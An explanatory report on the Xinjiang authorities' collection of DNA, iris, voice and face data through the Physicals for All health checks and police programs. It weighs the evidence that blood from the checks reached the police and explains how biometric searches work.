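# "Physicals for All" and the mass collection of DNA, iris, voice and face data in Xinjiang

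## What biometric data did the authorities in Xinjiang collect, and how?

Since 2016, the government of Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, has offered every resident free annual health checks under a program called Physicals for All. In 2017 the regional authorities ordered health staff to take blood for DNA analysis during the checks and send it to the police. Party officials and police officers were to photograph residents, scan their irises and take their fingerprints, mostly on home visits. Police had already begun recording people's voices. Most of these residents were not suspected of any crime.

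The fullest description of the plan is an official document from 2017. An English translation appears in *China*, a December 2017 news release from Human Rights Watch. Nobody outside the government knows how many DNA samples the authorities took. *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (2022), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, cites an estimate in the millions and notes that the authorities had denied collecting DNA through the health checks.

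### The region and the crackdown

The Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region covers a sixth of China's territory and has 25.85 million people. About 45 percent are Uyghurs, a Turkic and mostly Sunni Muslim people, and about 42 percent are Han Chinese, China's majority group. In 1953, over 75 percent were Uyghur and 7 percent were Han. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), the source of these figures, attributes the shift largely to Han migration, partly encouraged by government incentives. Xinjiang also has smaller Muslim groups, including Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Hui, and its population has historically been among the poorest in China.

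Riots broke out in the regional capital, Ürümqi, in July 2009, and attacks in other Chinese cities killed scores of people. In May 2014 the government launched what it called the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. Repression grew much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo moved from Tibet to become Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, the most powerful post in the region. According to Human Rights Watch's *Eradicating Ideological Viruses*, a 2018 study drawing on interviews with 58 former residents, officials then graded people as "trustworthy", "average" or "untrustworthy", hired tens of thousands of extra security staff, and held around one million people in political education camps. The government called the camps vocational training centers and has credited its campaign with ending terrorist attacks in the region. Human Rights Watch's *China*, a statement from August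 2026, describes a decade of repression amounting to crimes against humanity.

The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau is the region's police authority, with prefecture, city and county bureaus beneath it. But Party cadres, who are officials and state employees on assignment, handle much of the contact with households. Between 2014 and 2017, the authorities stationed 200,000 cadres in villages under the *fanghuiju* ("Visit, Benefit and Gather") scheme and ordered them to visit families regularly. The authorities later relied on these same cadres to collect fingerprints and iris scans.

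### What a biometric is

A biometric is a measurement of a person's body or behavior that can identify them. Examples include faces, fingerprints, iris patterns and voiceprints. A voiceprint, which some translators call a "voice pattern", is a numerical summary of a voice that software compares with other recordings. A DNA profile is a set of numbers describing a few variable stretches of a person's DNA, enough to match two samples or find relatives. Technicians can analyze the DNA later, without the person present, from a dried blood sample on a blood card.

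The Xinjiang authorities also recorded blood type, which is a much weaker identifier. Because many people share each type, it can only rule a person out. The other measurements are hard to escape once they are on file. A 2017 Human Rights Watch report on voice collection in China pointed out that a person can replace a password, but generally not a voice or a face.

### Passports, police purchases and quotas in 2016

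The passport rule began in Ili, a prefecture in northern Xinjiang. From June 1, 2016, anyone there who wanted a passport, an exit permit or a travel pass to Hong Kong or Taiwan had to give the police a DNA sample, fingerprints, a voice sample and a three-dimensional image. The *Ili Daily*, a Party newspaper, announced the change. Reporters from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, telephoned local police stations to check it for *Xinjiang Residents Must Give DNA, Voice-Print For Passports* (2016). An officer in Ili's Nilka county said that police drew blood at the station before the applicant went to the passport office, and that the rule also covered Han Chinese. An officer in Yarkand, in the south, knew only of a fingerprint requirement.

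At that stage the rule looks local. By October the northern city of Shihezi also required biometric data before processing an application, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Recalls Passports Across Xinjiang Amid Ongoing Security Crackdown*. A month later four immigration offices and a government-approved travel agency confirmed by telephone that the requirement applied to all passport applicants in Xinjiang, whatever their ethnicity. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2016), which reports those calls, is mainly about the police recall, in much of the region, of passports that residents already held. Owners who wanted them back had to apply for permission to travel. The biometric requirement applied only to people who planned to go abroad, but more and more of them had to deal with the police.

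Also in 2016, the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau issued a notice on building a system to collect three-dimensional portraits, voiceprints and DNA. The notice's text is not public, so outsiders do not know whom it targeted or how long police may keep the data. The items closely match what Ili demanded of passport applicants, which suggests a shared plan, though this is only a guess without the text.

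In September 2016 the regional bureau invited bids, at 60 million and 20 million yuan (about US$8.7 million and US$2.9 million), for 12 DNA sequencers, 30 PCR amplifiers and 1,000 batches of genotyping kits. PCR amplifiers copy chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to read. Four DNA experts told Human Rights Watch that the order suggested an intention to profile many people, but the group could not see the full tender and so could not judge the exact scale. The police bureau of Yopurga, a county in Kashgar prefecture, cited the regional notice in its own tender and gave the purpose as "stability maintenance", an official phrase that Human Rights Watch reads as a euphemism for silencing criticism and preventing protest.

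Police bureaus in Xinjiang also bought voice collection systems after the notice. In the city of Bole, an office that manages migrants from elsewhere in China listed 14 new systems in its annual report for 2016. Human Rights Watch found that one local police station had reported monthly biometric collection quotas for front-line officers. Such quotas give officers a reason to collect samples from anyone at hand, whether or not that person is a suspect.

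### Physicals for All

The health checks started in the same months. *Xinjiang's health campaigns benefit public* (2018), from the state news agency Xinhua, dates the offer of government-funded checks for all residents to September 2016. Mobile teams went first to Guma county in Hotan prefecture, Uchturpan county in Aksu and three counties in Ili, and then to the rest of the region. That first round ended in March 2017, according to state media accounts in Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs Forced to Undergo Medical Exams, DNA Sampling*. Human Rights Watch dates the 2017 round to roughly July to October. Jiang (2016), in *Free body check for Xinjiang people*, a picture report on the national health authority's website, gave the end of 2017 as the program's completion date, but the checks continued after that as a yearly event.

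The authorities said that Physicals for All was meant to improve local health services, screen people for major diseases and give every resident a digital health record. According to a government white paper summarized in Xinhua's *Xinjiang offers free annual health checkups for every resident* (2021), the program was meant to detect early signs of illness and had received 8.2 billion yuan since 2016. China Daily's *Remote healthcare scales new heights* (2020) describes ordinary-looking checks in a mountain village, where 90 families were due for blood tests, electrocardiograms, ultrasound scans and X-rays in one day. Regional health officials said that they arranged treatment for people whose results showed a problem, and transferred them to a better hospital if necessary.

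None of these aims involves the police. However, The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) reports, based on leaked police files, that some of the work in Ürümqi ran through police "convenience stations", street posts that also served as surveillance hubs. The written instruction linking the health checks to police files is part of a separate program.

### The Population Registration Program and its guidelines

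In February 2017 the Xinjiang government authorized a drive to verify every resident's identity record and add biometric data to it "in stages". Officials said this Population Registration Program would serve "scientific decision-making", poverty alleviation, better management and social stability. The Aksu government passed the program's undated working guidelines down to its lower offices on July 2, 2017, and put them on its website, where Human Rights Watch found them. One county in Tacheng prefecture planned to start collecting in mid-June and finish by the end of November.

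The office of a regional leadership committee on population services and real-name registration issued the guidelines. Human Rights Watch could not establish which department the office reported to. The police usually handle "population management" in China, so the office is probably connected to them. Under the guidelines, the police receive the blood samples either way.

The guidelines require the authorities to collect images, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65. They set no age limit for "focus personnel" and their immediate families. Focus personnel is the official label for people the authorities consider a threat to stability, and Chinese police apply it to dissidents, activists, people who petition the government with complaints, and anyone with a criminal record.

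County governments ran the work, and township governments and neighborhood committees supplied trained, certified staff. In each village or neighborhood, the local Party secretary led a team of local Party members, *fanghuiju* cadres and police who visited residents. The team started with each resident's hukou, the household registration that people in China need for schooling, passports and other services. A team member logged on to the program's platform with a handheld device and entered the resident's national ID number to bring up a form. The team then checked the resident's name, sex, ethnicity, date of birth, education and employer against the form.

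The team next collected photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, which it could do in people's homes or at a central collection point. Where there was no mobile network, staff could store the data on the device or write it on paper and upload it later.

County health bureaus were to collect blood separately, "as part of" Physicals for All, so that trained staff would do the sampling. They sent each person's blood type and blood card to the county police, who were to make DNA profiles from the cards. The first round of checks had ended in March 2017, so the order that Aksu circulated in July fits the second round better, though the missing date leaves some doubt. The lower age limit of 12 came from the registration drive and does not match the age groups in the medical program's first round, which were divided at 7, 15 and 65.

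The national ID number linked these records, so an official with access could use a name to find a person's face, iris or DNA profile. Staff took biometrics even from people who had no hukou, whom they then sent to register, and from people whose identity they could not verify, whose records they flagged and tried to match later.

The work proceeded from pilot areas outward, from villages to towns, and from focus personnel to "the ordinary masses", with the aim of collecting as much data as possible. The guidelines required staff to respect people's legal rights, sign for the data they collected, and neither falsify nor leak it, but these rules mainly protect the quality and secrecy of the database. Human Rights Watch found no requirement of informed consent and no sign that anyone could opt out.

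Another rule made the collection permanent by requiring police to check whether a person's biometrics were on file before handling any hukou business, and to collect whatever was missing. Enrolling a child in a public school or applying for a passport could trigger the check, so residents who had missed the home visit and the health check would still have to provide their biometrics at the police counter.

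People with a Xinjiang hukou who lived elsewhere in China had to give the same data to local offices of the Xinjiang population committees, or to local governments acting for Xinjiang. For people living in Xinjiang with a hukou from another province, the guidelines refer staff to the ordinary rules on migrants and do not specify which biometrics to take.

It is debatable whether Chinese law allowed any of this. The Criminal Procedure Law lets police take fingerprints and blood from suspects and victims, and Human Rights Watch concluded that it appears to limit collection to people connected with a specific criminal case. OHCHR points to counter-terrorism law, which gives police sweeping powers to collect and keep biometric data when acting against terrorism and "extremism". But a rule that selects people by age has no visible connection to either.

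### Local versions

Several local governments issued their own directives. Those in Ili and Tacheng repeat the regional text almost word for word. Tiemenguan, a city under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, set the minimum age for DNA collection at 14. The official tasks of the corps, or Bingtuan, are to settle and guard the border areas and to raise the Han share of the population, as ChinaFile's *American Company Sold DNA Analysis Equipment to Security Officials in Xinjiang* explains. Tiemenguan also told its propaganda officials to monitor online comments about the collection and to "guide and handle negative information", which suggests that the city expected complaints.

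The drives overlapped, and police could obtain the same kind of data from one person on several occasions.

| Data | Collector | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face images and fingerprints | Cadres and police | Home visits, collection points | 2017 guidelines, via Human Rights Watch |
| | Police | Passport applications | Radio Free Asia |
| Iris scans | Cadres and police | Home visits, collection points | 2017 guidelines, via Human Rights Watch |
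| Blood type | County health staff | Physicals for All | 2017 guidelines, via Human Rights Watch |
| DNA | County health staff | Physicals for All | 2017 guidelines, via Human Rights Watch |
| | Police | Passport applications | Radio Free Asia |
| Voice samples | Police | Passport applications, police questioning | Radio Free Asia; interviews by Human Rights Watch |

The 2017 guidelines do not name voiceprints, but their list of data ends with "and others", which could include voice. The evidence for voice collection comes from the passport rule, the 2016 notice and the purchases that followed it, and people who have left the region. One of them told Human Rights Watch that passport applicants read aloud from a sheet of paper, and that officers invited those who could not read to sing a song or tell a story. Another remembered police taking voice samples from everyone, and blood and other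 biometrics from anyone aged 15 to 70, an age range that matches neither the regional guidelines nor Tiemenguan's version.

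## How strong is the evidence that the health checks supplied DNA to the police?

There is strong evidence that the authorities ordered health staff to collect DNA for the police during Physicals for All, but weaker evidence that staff did so. Leaked police files link the checks to policing, and one former resident has described a "free health check" that consisted mostly of biometric collection, but nobody has published a DNA record from a health check. The lack of free consent is clearer, because officials pressed people to attend and the 2017 guidelines do not require staff to ask permission. The Xinjiang government denies that the checks collected DNA at all.

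### How Human Rights Watch built its case

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group based in New York, relied mainly on government documents, police tenders and state media reports that Chinese authorities had put online. It also used a few interviews.

Tenders show what equipment the police wanted to buy, but not whose DNA they would test with it. Human Rights Watch's May 2017 report on the Xinjiang tenders also drew on police notices and social media posts from other parts of China, where people described officers taking their DNA at home, school or work without showing a warrant. In October 2013, police in Shandong province took DNA from more than 5,000 male students at one college. The school said this was for a database of migrants, while the police said it was to solve thefts on campus. Such cases make it plausible that police in Xinjiang would take DNA from people who were not suspects,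 but they also show that Chinese police could do so without a health program.

State media reports show which instructions officials were willing to publicize. They also give participation figures, although officials had a reason to report high attendance. Interviews can establish how officials treated people. But patients cannot see what happens to their blood afterwards, so even an honest, detailed account of a health check cannot show whether the police received a sample.

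Only the 2017 guidelines explicitly connect blood from the checks to police DNA profiling, and most of the case depends on them. Human Rights Watch translated the guidelines in full, so readers can check its interpretation. Its news release stated as fact that authorities were collecting DNA through the checks, but its main source was an instruction, not a record of collection.

The guidelines set an age range for most people and did not assign iris scans to health staff, but some coverage blurred these details further. *Police in Xinjiang province gather biometric data under guise of health programme* (Dyer, 2017), a news item in the medical journal BMJ, cited Human Rights Watch for the claim that the health program was part of a police operation to take DNA, iris scans and blood types from all 22 million residents.

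### The order to collect DNA

The guidelines are very probably genuine. They were on a government website, and several local governments issued their own versions.

Chinese state media also confirmed part of their content. On December 13, 2017, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lu Kang dismissed the Human Rights Watch findings as false. However, the Party-run Global Times, citing government documents, reported that DNA, iris and blood type information in Korla would go into a local biological database. Yining was to gather similar data for a population database that government departments could share. The state broadcaster CGTN published these details in *China dismisses HRW report on alleged Xinjiang rights violation as false* (Bhaya, 2017). A professor quoted by the Global Times defended the collection as a national security measure that harmed nobody.

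A newspaper defending the government had no reason to invent a DNA database, so its report is good evidence that at least two places had orders to collect DNA. As Bhaya describes it, though, the report does not say that the samples came from health checks.

In August 2017, a month after Aksu circulated the guidelines, China's top domestic security official, Meng Jianzhu, called for using a DNA database to maintain stability in Xinjiang, according to BuzzFeed News' *China Is Vacuuming Up DNA Samples From Xinjiang's Muslims*.

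### Whether health staff carried out the order

The Xinjiang government's denial is narrower than Lu's. In a statement the New York Times reported in 2019, it said that it did not collect DNA samples as part of the free checks, and that the DNA machines its officials had bought were for "internal use". The Australian broadcaster SBS republished a version of the article as *China uses DNA to track its people. The US is helping*. The denial does not rule out that police collected DNA in other ways. It could also be true if health bureaus never followed the guidelines, but the statement, as reported, does not explain why the guidelines told them to take blood cards during the checks.

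The same article contains the most detailed account from a named participant. Tahir Imin, a Uyghur who was 38 at the time, went to what the authorities called a free health check. Staff drew his blood, scanned his face, recorded his voice and took his fingerprints, but did not check his heart or kidneys. When he asked for the results, they told him he had no right to ask and could go to the police if he wanted to know more.

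Imin's account undermines the claim that the checks were purely medical, but it does not fully match the guidelines, which kept blood collection separate from the rest. He describes one session for everything. He may have attended a police collection session that officials presented as a health check, or local officials may have combined the two programs for convenience. Either way, he could not know whether anyone made a DNA profile from his blood.

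The police files that The Intercept obtained are stronger evidence of police involvement. The 52-gigabyte database has close to 250 million rows and centers on Ürümqi. According to The Intercept, it includes reports that residents complained about poor hygiene at the police convenience stations where staff did Physicals for All work. The complaints suggest that staff were doing something physical, such as drawing blood, since few people would worry about hygiene when being photographed. Other reports describe how officials punished people who did not submit biometric and biographical information by reporting them to the police, fining them and sometimes making them formally renounce their behavior.

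Darren Byler, an anthropologist at the University of Colorado who examined the files, concluded that the checks were clearly part of the policing system. The Intercept also quotes a plan to carry out "physical checkup" work on students returning to a medical institute, using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that combines data on residents and sends officers instructions to investigate people. Staff were to alert a national security team if they found "suspicious labels". The Intercept reads this as evidence that police used students' physical exams, but the passage mentions no medical test and could describe a background check with a medical-sounding name.

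The Intercept also says that residents had to give DNA under the program, though it quotes no DNA records from the database. Its findings make the government's account of a purely medical program hard to believe, but they do not show how many blood cards, if any, went from clinics to police laboratories.

Later official statements do little to clarify whether the checks supplied DNA to the police. *Xinjiang debunks accusations of 'birth-control' measures on Uygurs* (Liu and Fan, 2020) reports that in August 2020 Mutalip Roz, the head of the regional health commission, said the checks existed to help people get early treatment. Roz was answering a different accusation, that officials used the checks to find people who had broken birth limits. *Blinken's remarks on Xinjiang, Xizang absurd* (Global Times, 2023) reports a much broader denial by the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin, who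 rejected as absurd a US allegation that China was collecting DNA and other biometric information in Xinjiang and Tibet. That denial is difficult to reconcile with the newspaper's own report on Korla in 2017.

### Consent

Official media said people should take part in the checks voluntarily, but local officials had orders to bring everyone in. Human Rights Watch found an October 2017 report in which the Ili health authorities said the government had to ensure that everyone who should attend did. It also found that the *Ili Evening Post* had told cadres in June to "work hard to convince" unwilling people.

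It also interviewed an unnamed Uyghur man who took part in Kashgar in 2016. His neighborhood committee demanded that residents attend, and he thought officials would treat refusal as a sign of political disloyalty. He never received his results. His account is good evidence of pressure to attend, but he took part before the guidelines reached Aksu, and he does not mention DNA in the published interview.

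People inside Xinjiang gave Radio Free Asia similar accounts in 2017. An official in the south said everyone in her department had to attend, and the forms asked for each person's ethnicity and religion. A student in Hotan said her college required all students to take part, and staff told her only that she was healthy. A Party official in Guma county did not know why everyone was being examined and said his office was following orders from above. State media reported that over 98 percent of people in southern Xinjiang had attended. A voluntary program would probably not reach that rate in a few months.

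The checks also had medical benefits. Chinese press reports quoted participants who had received treatment for illnesses they did not know they had, and some said the checks had saved their lives. A farmer in Kashgar prefecture told Radio Free Asia that he and his family were happy to have free checkups. State media had an interest in publishing such stories, but the farmer was speaking to a foreign broadcaster that the Chinese government dislikes, so his view carries some weight. These accounts are consistent with the guidelines, because staff could test a person's blood for disease and also fill a blood card for the police.

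It is less certain what participants knew about DNA. Human Rights Watch found that press reports and official documents about the checks listed ultrasound scans, electrocardiograms and routine blood tests, but not DNA. Radio Free Asia wrote that official reports did list DNA, but it did not quote those reports, and none of the residents it quoted mentioned DNA. Human Rights Watch said it was unclear whether staff told participants that the authorities intended to collect and keep their DNA. The evidence that people could not easily refuse a check is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials deceived them about its purpose.

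### What the United Nations found

UN bodies have added little direct evidence about the health checks. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *Concluding observations on the combined fourteenth to seventeenth periodic reports of China* (2018) noted reports of mandatory collection of biometric data, including DNA samples and iris scans, from large groups of Uyghurs. The news site China Digital Times reproduces the passage. The committee was expressing concern about other people's reports, not separately confirming them.

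OHCHR's August 2022 assessment drew on 40 interviews, official documents, satellite images and several sets of leaked files, including the Ürümqi police database. OHCHR judged that some of the leaked documents were highly likely to be authentic, but could not verify others. It cited them only where they agreed with other sources, and never based a finding on them alone. This is a sensible way to treat The Intercept's material too.

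The assessment found signs of a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance directed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. Its privacy section gives iris scans and facial images as examples of biometric collection. The assessment does not mention DNA or Physicals for All, so it supports the claim of broader surveillance but does not help establish where the police got their DNA samples.

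China attached a 131-page reply to the UN assessment. Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang* says the reply accused critics of double standards and claimed that security cameras in Xinjiang followed international practice and did not target any ethnic group. This defence of the cameras does not address whether the police received DNA from blood samples taken at the health checks. A Xinjiang spokesman, quoted in China Services Info's *Xinjiang hits back over UN assessment*, said the assessment relied mainly on false information from "anti-China forces" and ignored what the government had provided.

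### How many people attended

Claims that China took DNA from tens of millions of people in Xinjiang often rely on attendance figures for the health checks, which do not show how many people had their DNA taken.

| Period | Reported attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 to March 2017 | 17.5 million | State media, via Radio Free Asia |
| 2017 round | 18.8 million | Xinhua, via Human Rights Watch |
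| 2016 and 2017 together | Nearly 36 million | Xinhua, via SBS |

The two rounds add up to 36.3 million visits, but Xinjiang had about 24.5 million residents, so many people must have attended twice. If each round counted each person once, at least 11.8 million people took part in both. *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022*, a Citizen Lab study (Dirks 2022), reports that the total had reached 53.8 million visits by 2019. The police need only one DNA profile per person, so repeat visits would add little to a database.

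The state media figures are also inconsistent. They put attendance in the first round at more than 90 percent of residents, but 17.5 million attendees is only about 71 percent of 24.5 million residents. Officials may have calculated the percentage from a total that left out some groups, such as migrants.

Attendance also differs from the number of DNA profiles because of age. The first round included infants and people over 65, but the guidelines required DNA only from people aged 12 to 65 and from focus personnel and their immediate families of any age. Most or all of the first round probably took place before the guidelines existed. The 18.8 million people in the 2017 round are therefore a better starting point for estimating the number of profiles, though that figure is still too high.

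### How many samples the police could process

An official at the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau confirmed in May 2017 that the bureau was buying at least $8.7 million of DNA equipment, according to an Associated Press story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Reporters for the journal *Nature* confirmed the order for 12 sequencers and spoke to people involved in the sale. According to their article, republished in Scientific American as *China Expands DNA Data Grab in Troubled Western Region*, eight of the machines came from the US company Thermo Fisher Scientific and four from Chinese makers, and the sequencers could process up to 2,000 samples a day.

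Yves Moreau, a computational biologist at the University of Leuven in Belgium, gave the Associated Press a much higher figure, up to 10,000 samples a day at full capacity. Neither article shows the calculation. Divided equally among 12 machines, the two figures come to about 170 and 830 samples per machine per day, so part of the difference may come from how many hours a day the machines were assumed to run.

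The time needed to profile one sample from each of the 18.8 million participants is the number of samples divided by the daily rate:

- At 2,000 a day, it would take 9,400 days, or about 26 years.
- At 10,000 a day, it would take 1,880 days, or about 5 years.

If the machines had started when the 2017 round ended in October and run every day since, they would have processed about 6.6 million samples by December 2026 at the lower rate. At the higher rate, they would have finished all 18.8 million around the end of 2022. The machines in this one order could therefore have produced millions of profiles over several years, but not profiles of everyone within months of the checks.

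The true number could be higher, because the calculation leaves out any other police laboratories, outside contractors and later purchases. There may well have been other equipment, since the guidelines told county police to do the profiling but the regional bureau placed this order. The number could also be lower, because machines break down, some samples need a second test, and police also had samples from crimes and passport applications to process. The police could also store blood cards and profile them later, or only when they became interested in a particular person, so a slow laboratory would limit the number of searchable profiles but not the number of stored samples.

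Experts disagreed about what the purchase meant. Sumio Sugano, a genomics researcher at the University of Tokyo, told *Nature* that the capacity went well beyond the needs of routine forensic work. Moreau thought it legitimate to worry that the authorities might plan to profile a large share of Uyghurs, or even all of them. Sara Katsanis of Duke University said any country could be expected to expand police surveillance, but she worried about how police in Xinjiang were obtaining DNA. The purchase fits the order in the guidelines well, but the machines would also be useful to police who took samples at police stations.

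### The comparison with Tibet

The Tibet Autonomous Region had its own Physicals for All program, which Human Rights Watch dates to 2013. In 2020 some researchers outside China cited official news about those checks as evidence that mass DNA collection had begun in Tibet in 2013. But Human Rights Watch investigated in 2022 and found no information that the authorities there had used the program to collect DNA.

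Police in Tibet collected DNA themselves. In April 2022, for example, they took samples from children in at least three kindergartens in Nyemo county. Dirks estimates that police in Tibet collected between about 919,000 and 1.2 million samples from June 2016 to July 2022, or a quarter to a third of the population. To avoid overstating the total, Dirks did not count reports of health workers taking blood at medical checks. Many reports mention blood tests at Tibet's annual exams, but Dirks found no clear sign that the exams were mainly for security.

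The Tibetan case shows that a mass health program and a mass DNA program can exist in the same region without one supplying the other. A blood test at a free checkup in Xinjiang is therefore not enough to show that the police received DNA. Chinese rules allow the state to use stored genetic samples for national security, so police could obtain Tibet's medical samples, but Dirks found no public record of police using them. There is a written order to send blood cards from Xinjiang's checks to the police, and neither Dirks nor Human Rights Watch reports a similar order for Tibet.

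## How can the data be used to identify people?

Police can use biometric data to check that someone is the person on their ID card, or to identify an unknown person from their face, voice, iris or blood. According to leaked police records, officers in Xinjiang search for people by face. There is less evidence about how they use iris scans and voiceprints. Police could use a DNA database built from the health checks to identify most people in the region and many of their relatives, but nobody has published a record of them doing so.

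| Data | Evidence of use in Xinjiang |
|---|---|
| Face images | Documented: police searches and checkpoint checks |
| Iris scans | Regional database documented; checkpoint use reported in less detail |
| Voiceprints | Collection documented; automatic monitoring of calls possible, but documented only as a trial in Anhui |
| DNA profiles | Mass profiling planned; searches for people or relatives possible |
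| Faces predicted from DNA | Research only |

### How a search works

Software reduces each photograph or recording to a template, a string of numbers describing the features that best distinguish people, and then compares the templates. Two templates from the same person are similar but rarely identical, because lighting, age or a bad microphone changes the measurement. The operator therefore sets a similarity threshold above which the software reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

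Checking a face against an ID card takes one comparison. A one-to-many search compares the face with every record in a database, so even rare errors add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two different people's faces match once in 100,000 comparisons, and that the database holds 20 million people. The expected number of wrong candidates per search is:

20,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 200

If each person has only one record, at most one candidate can be correct. The same software searching a watch list of 10,000 people would return a wrong candidate only about once in ten searches. These error rates were not measured on any system in Xinjiang. Police can also shorten the list of candidates by filtering for sex, age or district, or by looking only at the highest-scoring matches.

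### Face images

The best evidence of face searches comes from the leaked Ürümqi police database. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* includes a screenshot from a phone app that police used at checkpoints and during street stops. The app returned five candidates for one face. The top candidate, with a score of 95.58, came from a database of long-term residents. His record listed him as a border control subject under "backflow prevention", a campaign to stop people bringing unwelcome ideas home from abroad. The instructions in it were to arrest him immediately if he was the right man, and otherwise to collect information.

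The Intercept describes the score as a 95.58 percent likelihood that the match was correct. But face recognition scores usually measure how similar two faces are, and a high score is weaker evidence of a match when the software has searched millions of faces. The officer still had to decide whether the man in front of him was the man on the screen, and a mistake could lead to an arrest.

The files also show that during one week in April 2018, officers at 40 convenience stations in Ürümqi's Qidaowan precinct, which had about 30,000 residents, ran face recognition on 935 people and found no suspects. Byler, the anthropologist who examined the files, took the number as a sign that police were using AI to a significant extent. But it is only about three checks per station per day, so officers were probably choosing whom to check rather than scanning everyone who passed. They searched 2,057 people's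 phones in the same week.

Many checkpoints check a person's face against their ID card. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, put her ID on a scanner at a shopping mall in 2019 and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She remembered that outside her own police precinct she should pretend to have forgotten her card and act like a wealthy Han student. If pretending usually worked, the card probably triggered the alarm, and the camera only confirmed that the card was hers. Pretending could also have worked because guards waved through people who looked Han.

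Some cameras sort faces by apparent ethnicity without identifying anyone. Healy (2021), in testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal on research by the surveillance publication IPVM, calls this "Uyghur face detection". The software needs example faces for training, but not a database of named residents. It can lead police to stop a stranger for looking Uyghur, and they can then get the person's name from a face search or an ID card.

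### Iris scans

The iris is the colored ring around the pupil. A camera photographs its texture, usually in near-infrared light, and software converts the pattern into a code of ones and zeros. The software compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ. Codes from different eyes differ at about half the positions, while two scans of the same eye differ at far fewer. This gap makes iris scans well suited to searching large populations, although most scanners work only if the person stands close and looks at the camera.

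Citizen Lab's *Mass Iris Scan Collection in Qinghai* (2022) cites a 2018 evaluation in which the most accurate algorithms had a false negative rate of 1 in 150 and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. These identification rates normally apply to a whole search, not to each comparison, so they should not be multiplied by the size of the database as in the face example. Newer systems may do better.

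A contractor built China's first regionwide iris database in Xinjiang around 2017. It can hold samples from up to 30 million people, more than the region's population, according to *China’s expanding surveillance state* (2022), a New York Times investigation. The capacity suggests the authorities planned to include everyone, but it does not show how many people they have enrolled. The contractor later won contracts for large databases elsewhere in China.

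Sources give less detail about what police do with the iris scans. *Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021) mentions iris scanners at checkpoints, train stations and mosques, but gives no figures for searches or arrests. Citizen Lab found no single official justification for mass iris collection in Qinghai, a province southeast of Xinjiang, and thought police might want the scans for several purposes.

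### Voiceprints

Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, while speech recognition identifies the words. The Chinese company iFlytek does both. It was the designated supplier of voice collection systems bought by police in Xinjiang and the eastern province of Anhui. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that iFlytek had also helped China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, build a national voice database. The company said that a laboratory it ran with the ministry had helped solve cases in Xinjiang, and that it could build AI systems for Uyghur and Tibetan. It had commercial reasons to advertise these abilities, and it did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

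Police in Anhui had collected 70,000 voiceprints by 2015 and later tried using such data on live phone calls. In February 2017, according to the Chinese news site The Paper, the system recognized a known scammer's voice as the caller was telling a woman in Huainan how to transfer money. It alerted the police, who cut off the call. The case shows that the system worked at least once, but not how many scammers it missed or how many innocent callers it flagged. Xinjiang police were also collecting voiceprints and had the same supplier, iFlytek, so a similar system there was possible, but the 2017 findings on the company do not include one.

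A speech recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that a system of that period could monitor at most 50 phone lines at once for one target's voice. That limit is almost certainly out of date. Comparing two voiceprints takes very little computing power, and computers have become much faster at the harder step of turning speech into a voiceprint.

Voice recognition has also become more accurate, mainly because neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, have replaced older statistical methods. On VoxCeleb, a public test that uses recordings of celebrity interviews, the error rate fell from about 8 percent in 2017 to under 1 percent by 2020, measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at equal rates. Phone calls can be harder to match because they may be short or noisy, and because emotion changes a voice. Even at a 1 percent error rate,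 a system searching for one person's voice would raise about 10,000 false alarms in every million calls. Police could choose a much stricter threshold, but they would then miss the target more often.

Police in Zhongshan, a city in southeastern China, sought devices that could record sound within at least 300 feet of street cameras, so that software could add people's voiceprints to a database. The New York Times found the plan in a bidding document, which does not show whether the police installed the devices.

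### DNA profiles and relatives

Each number in a DNA profile is how many times a small pattern repeats in a short stretch of DNA. A profile covers around 20 of these stretches, and the counts vary between people. Everyone has two counts for each stretch, one inherited from each parent.

Two good samples from the same person give the same profile, and a coincidental match is extremely unlikely. If one person in ten shared a given result at each of the 20 stretches, and the stretches were independent, the chance that an unrelated person matched at all of them would be 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A search of 20 million complete profiles would therefore almost never find the wrong person, unless that person was an identical twin or someone had mislabeled a sample. Damaged or mixed samples from a crime scene give weaker results. A perfect match shows whose DNA it is, but not when or why it was there.

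Profiles can also lead police to people who never gave a sample. A parent and child share at least one number at nearly every stretch. At any given stretch, full siblings have a one in four chance of sharing both numbers by descent, a one in two chance of sharing one, and a one in four chance of sharing neither. Unrelated people share some numbers by coincidence, so a search for a sibling in a large database can return many false leads. Police can narrow these down with family records or DNA from the Y chromosome, which passes almost unchanged from father to son.

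The 2017 guidelines required DNA from the immediate families of focus personnel. This DNA would make it easier to identify a missing or unknown relative, although the guidelines do not give that as the reason for collecting it.

Before the health checks began, police in Xinjiang already planned to contribute to a national DNA database. In 2015 the police bureau of the Bingtuan announced that it would buy equipment for analyzing DNA and adding it to such a database, according to procurement documents that ChinaFile found. National police databases held DNA from 40 million people by 2017, and the total had passed 80 million profiles by July 2019. It is unclear how many came from Xinjiang.

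### Predicting a face from DNA

A blood card preserves all of a person's DNA, which researchers can use to predict appearance or ancestry, a technique called DNA phenotyping. The numbers in an ordinary DNA profile contain very little information about appearance.

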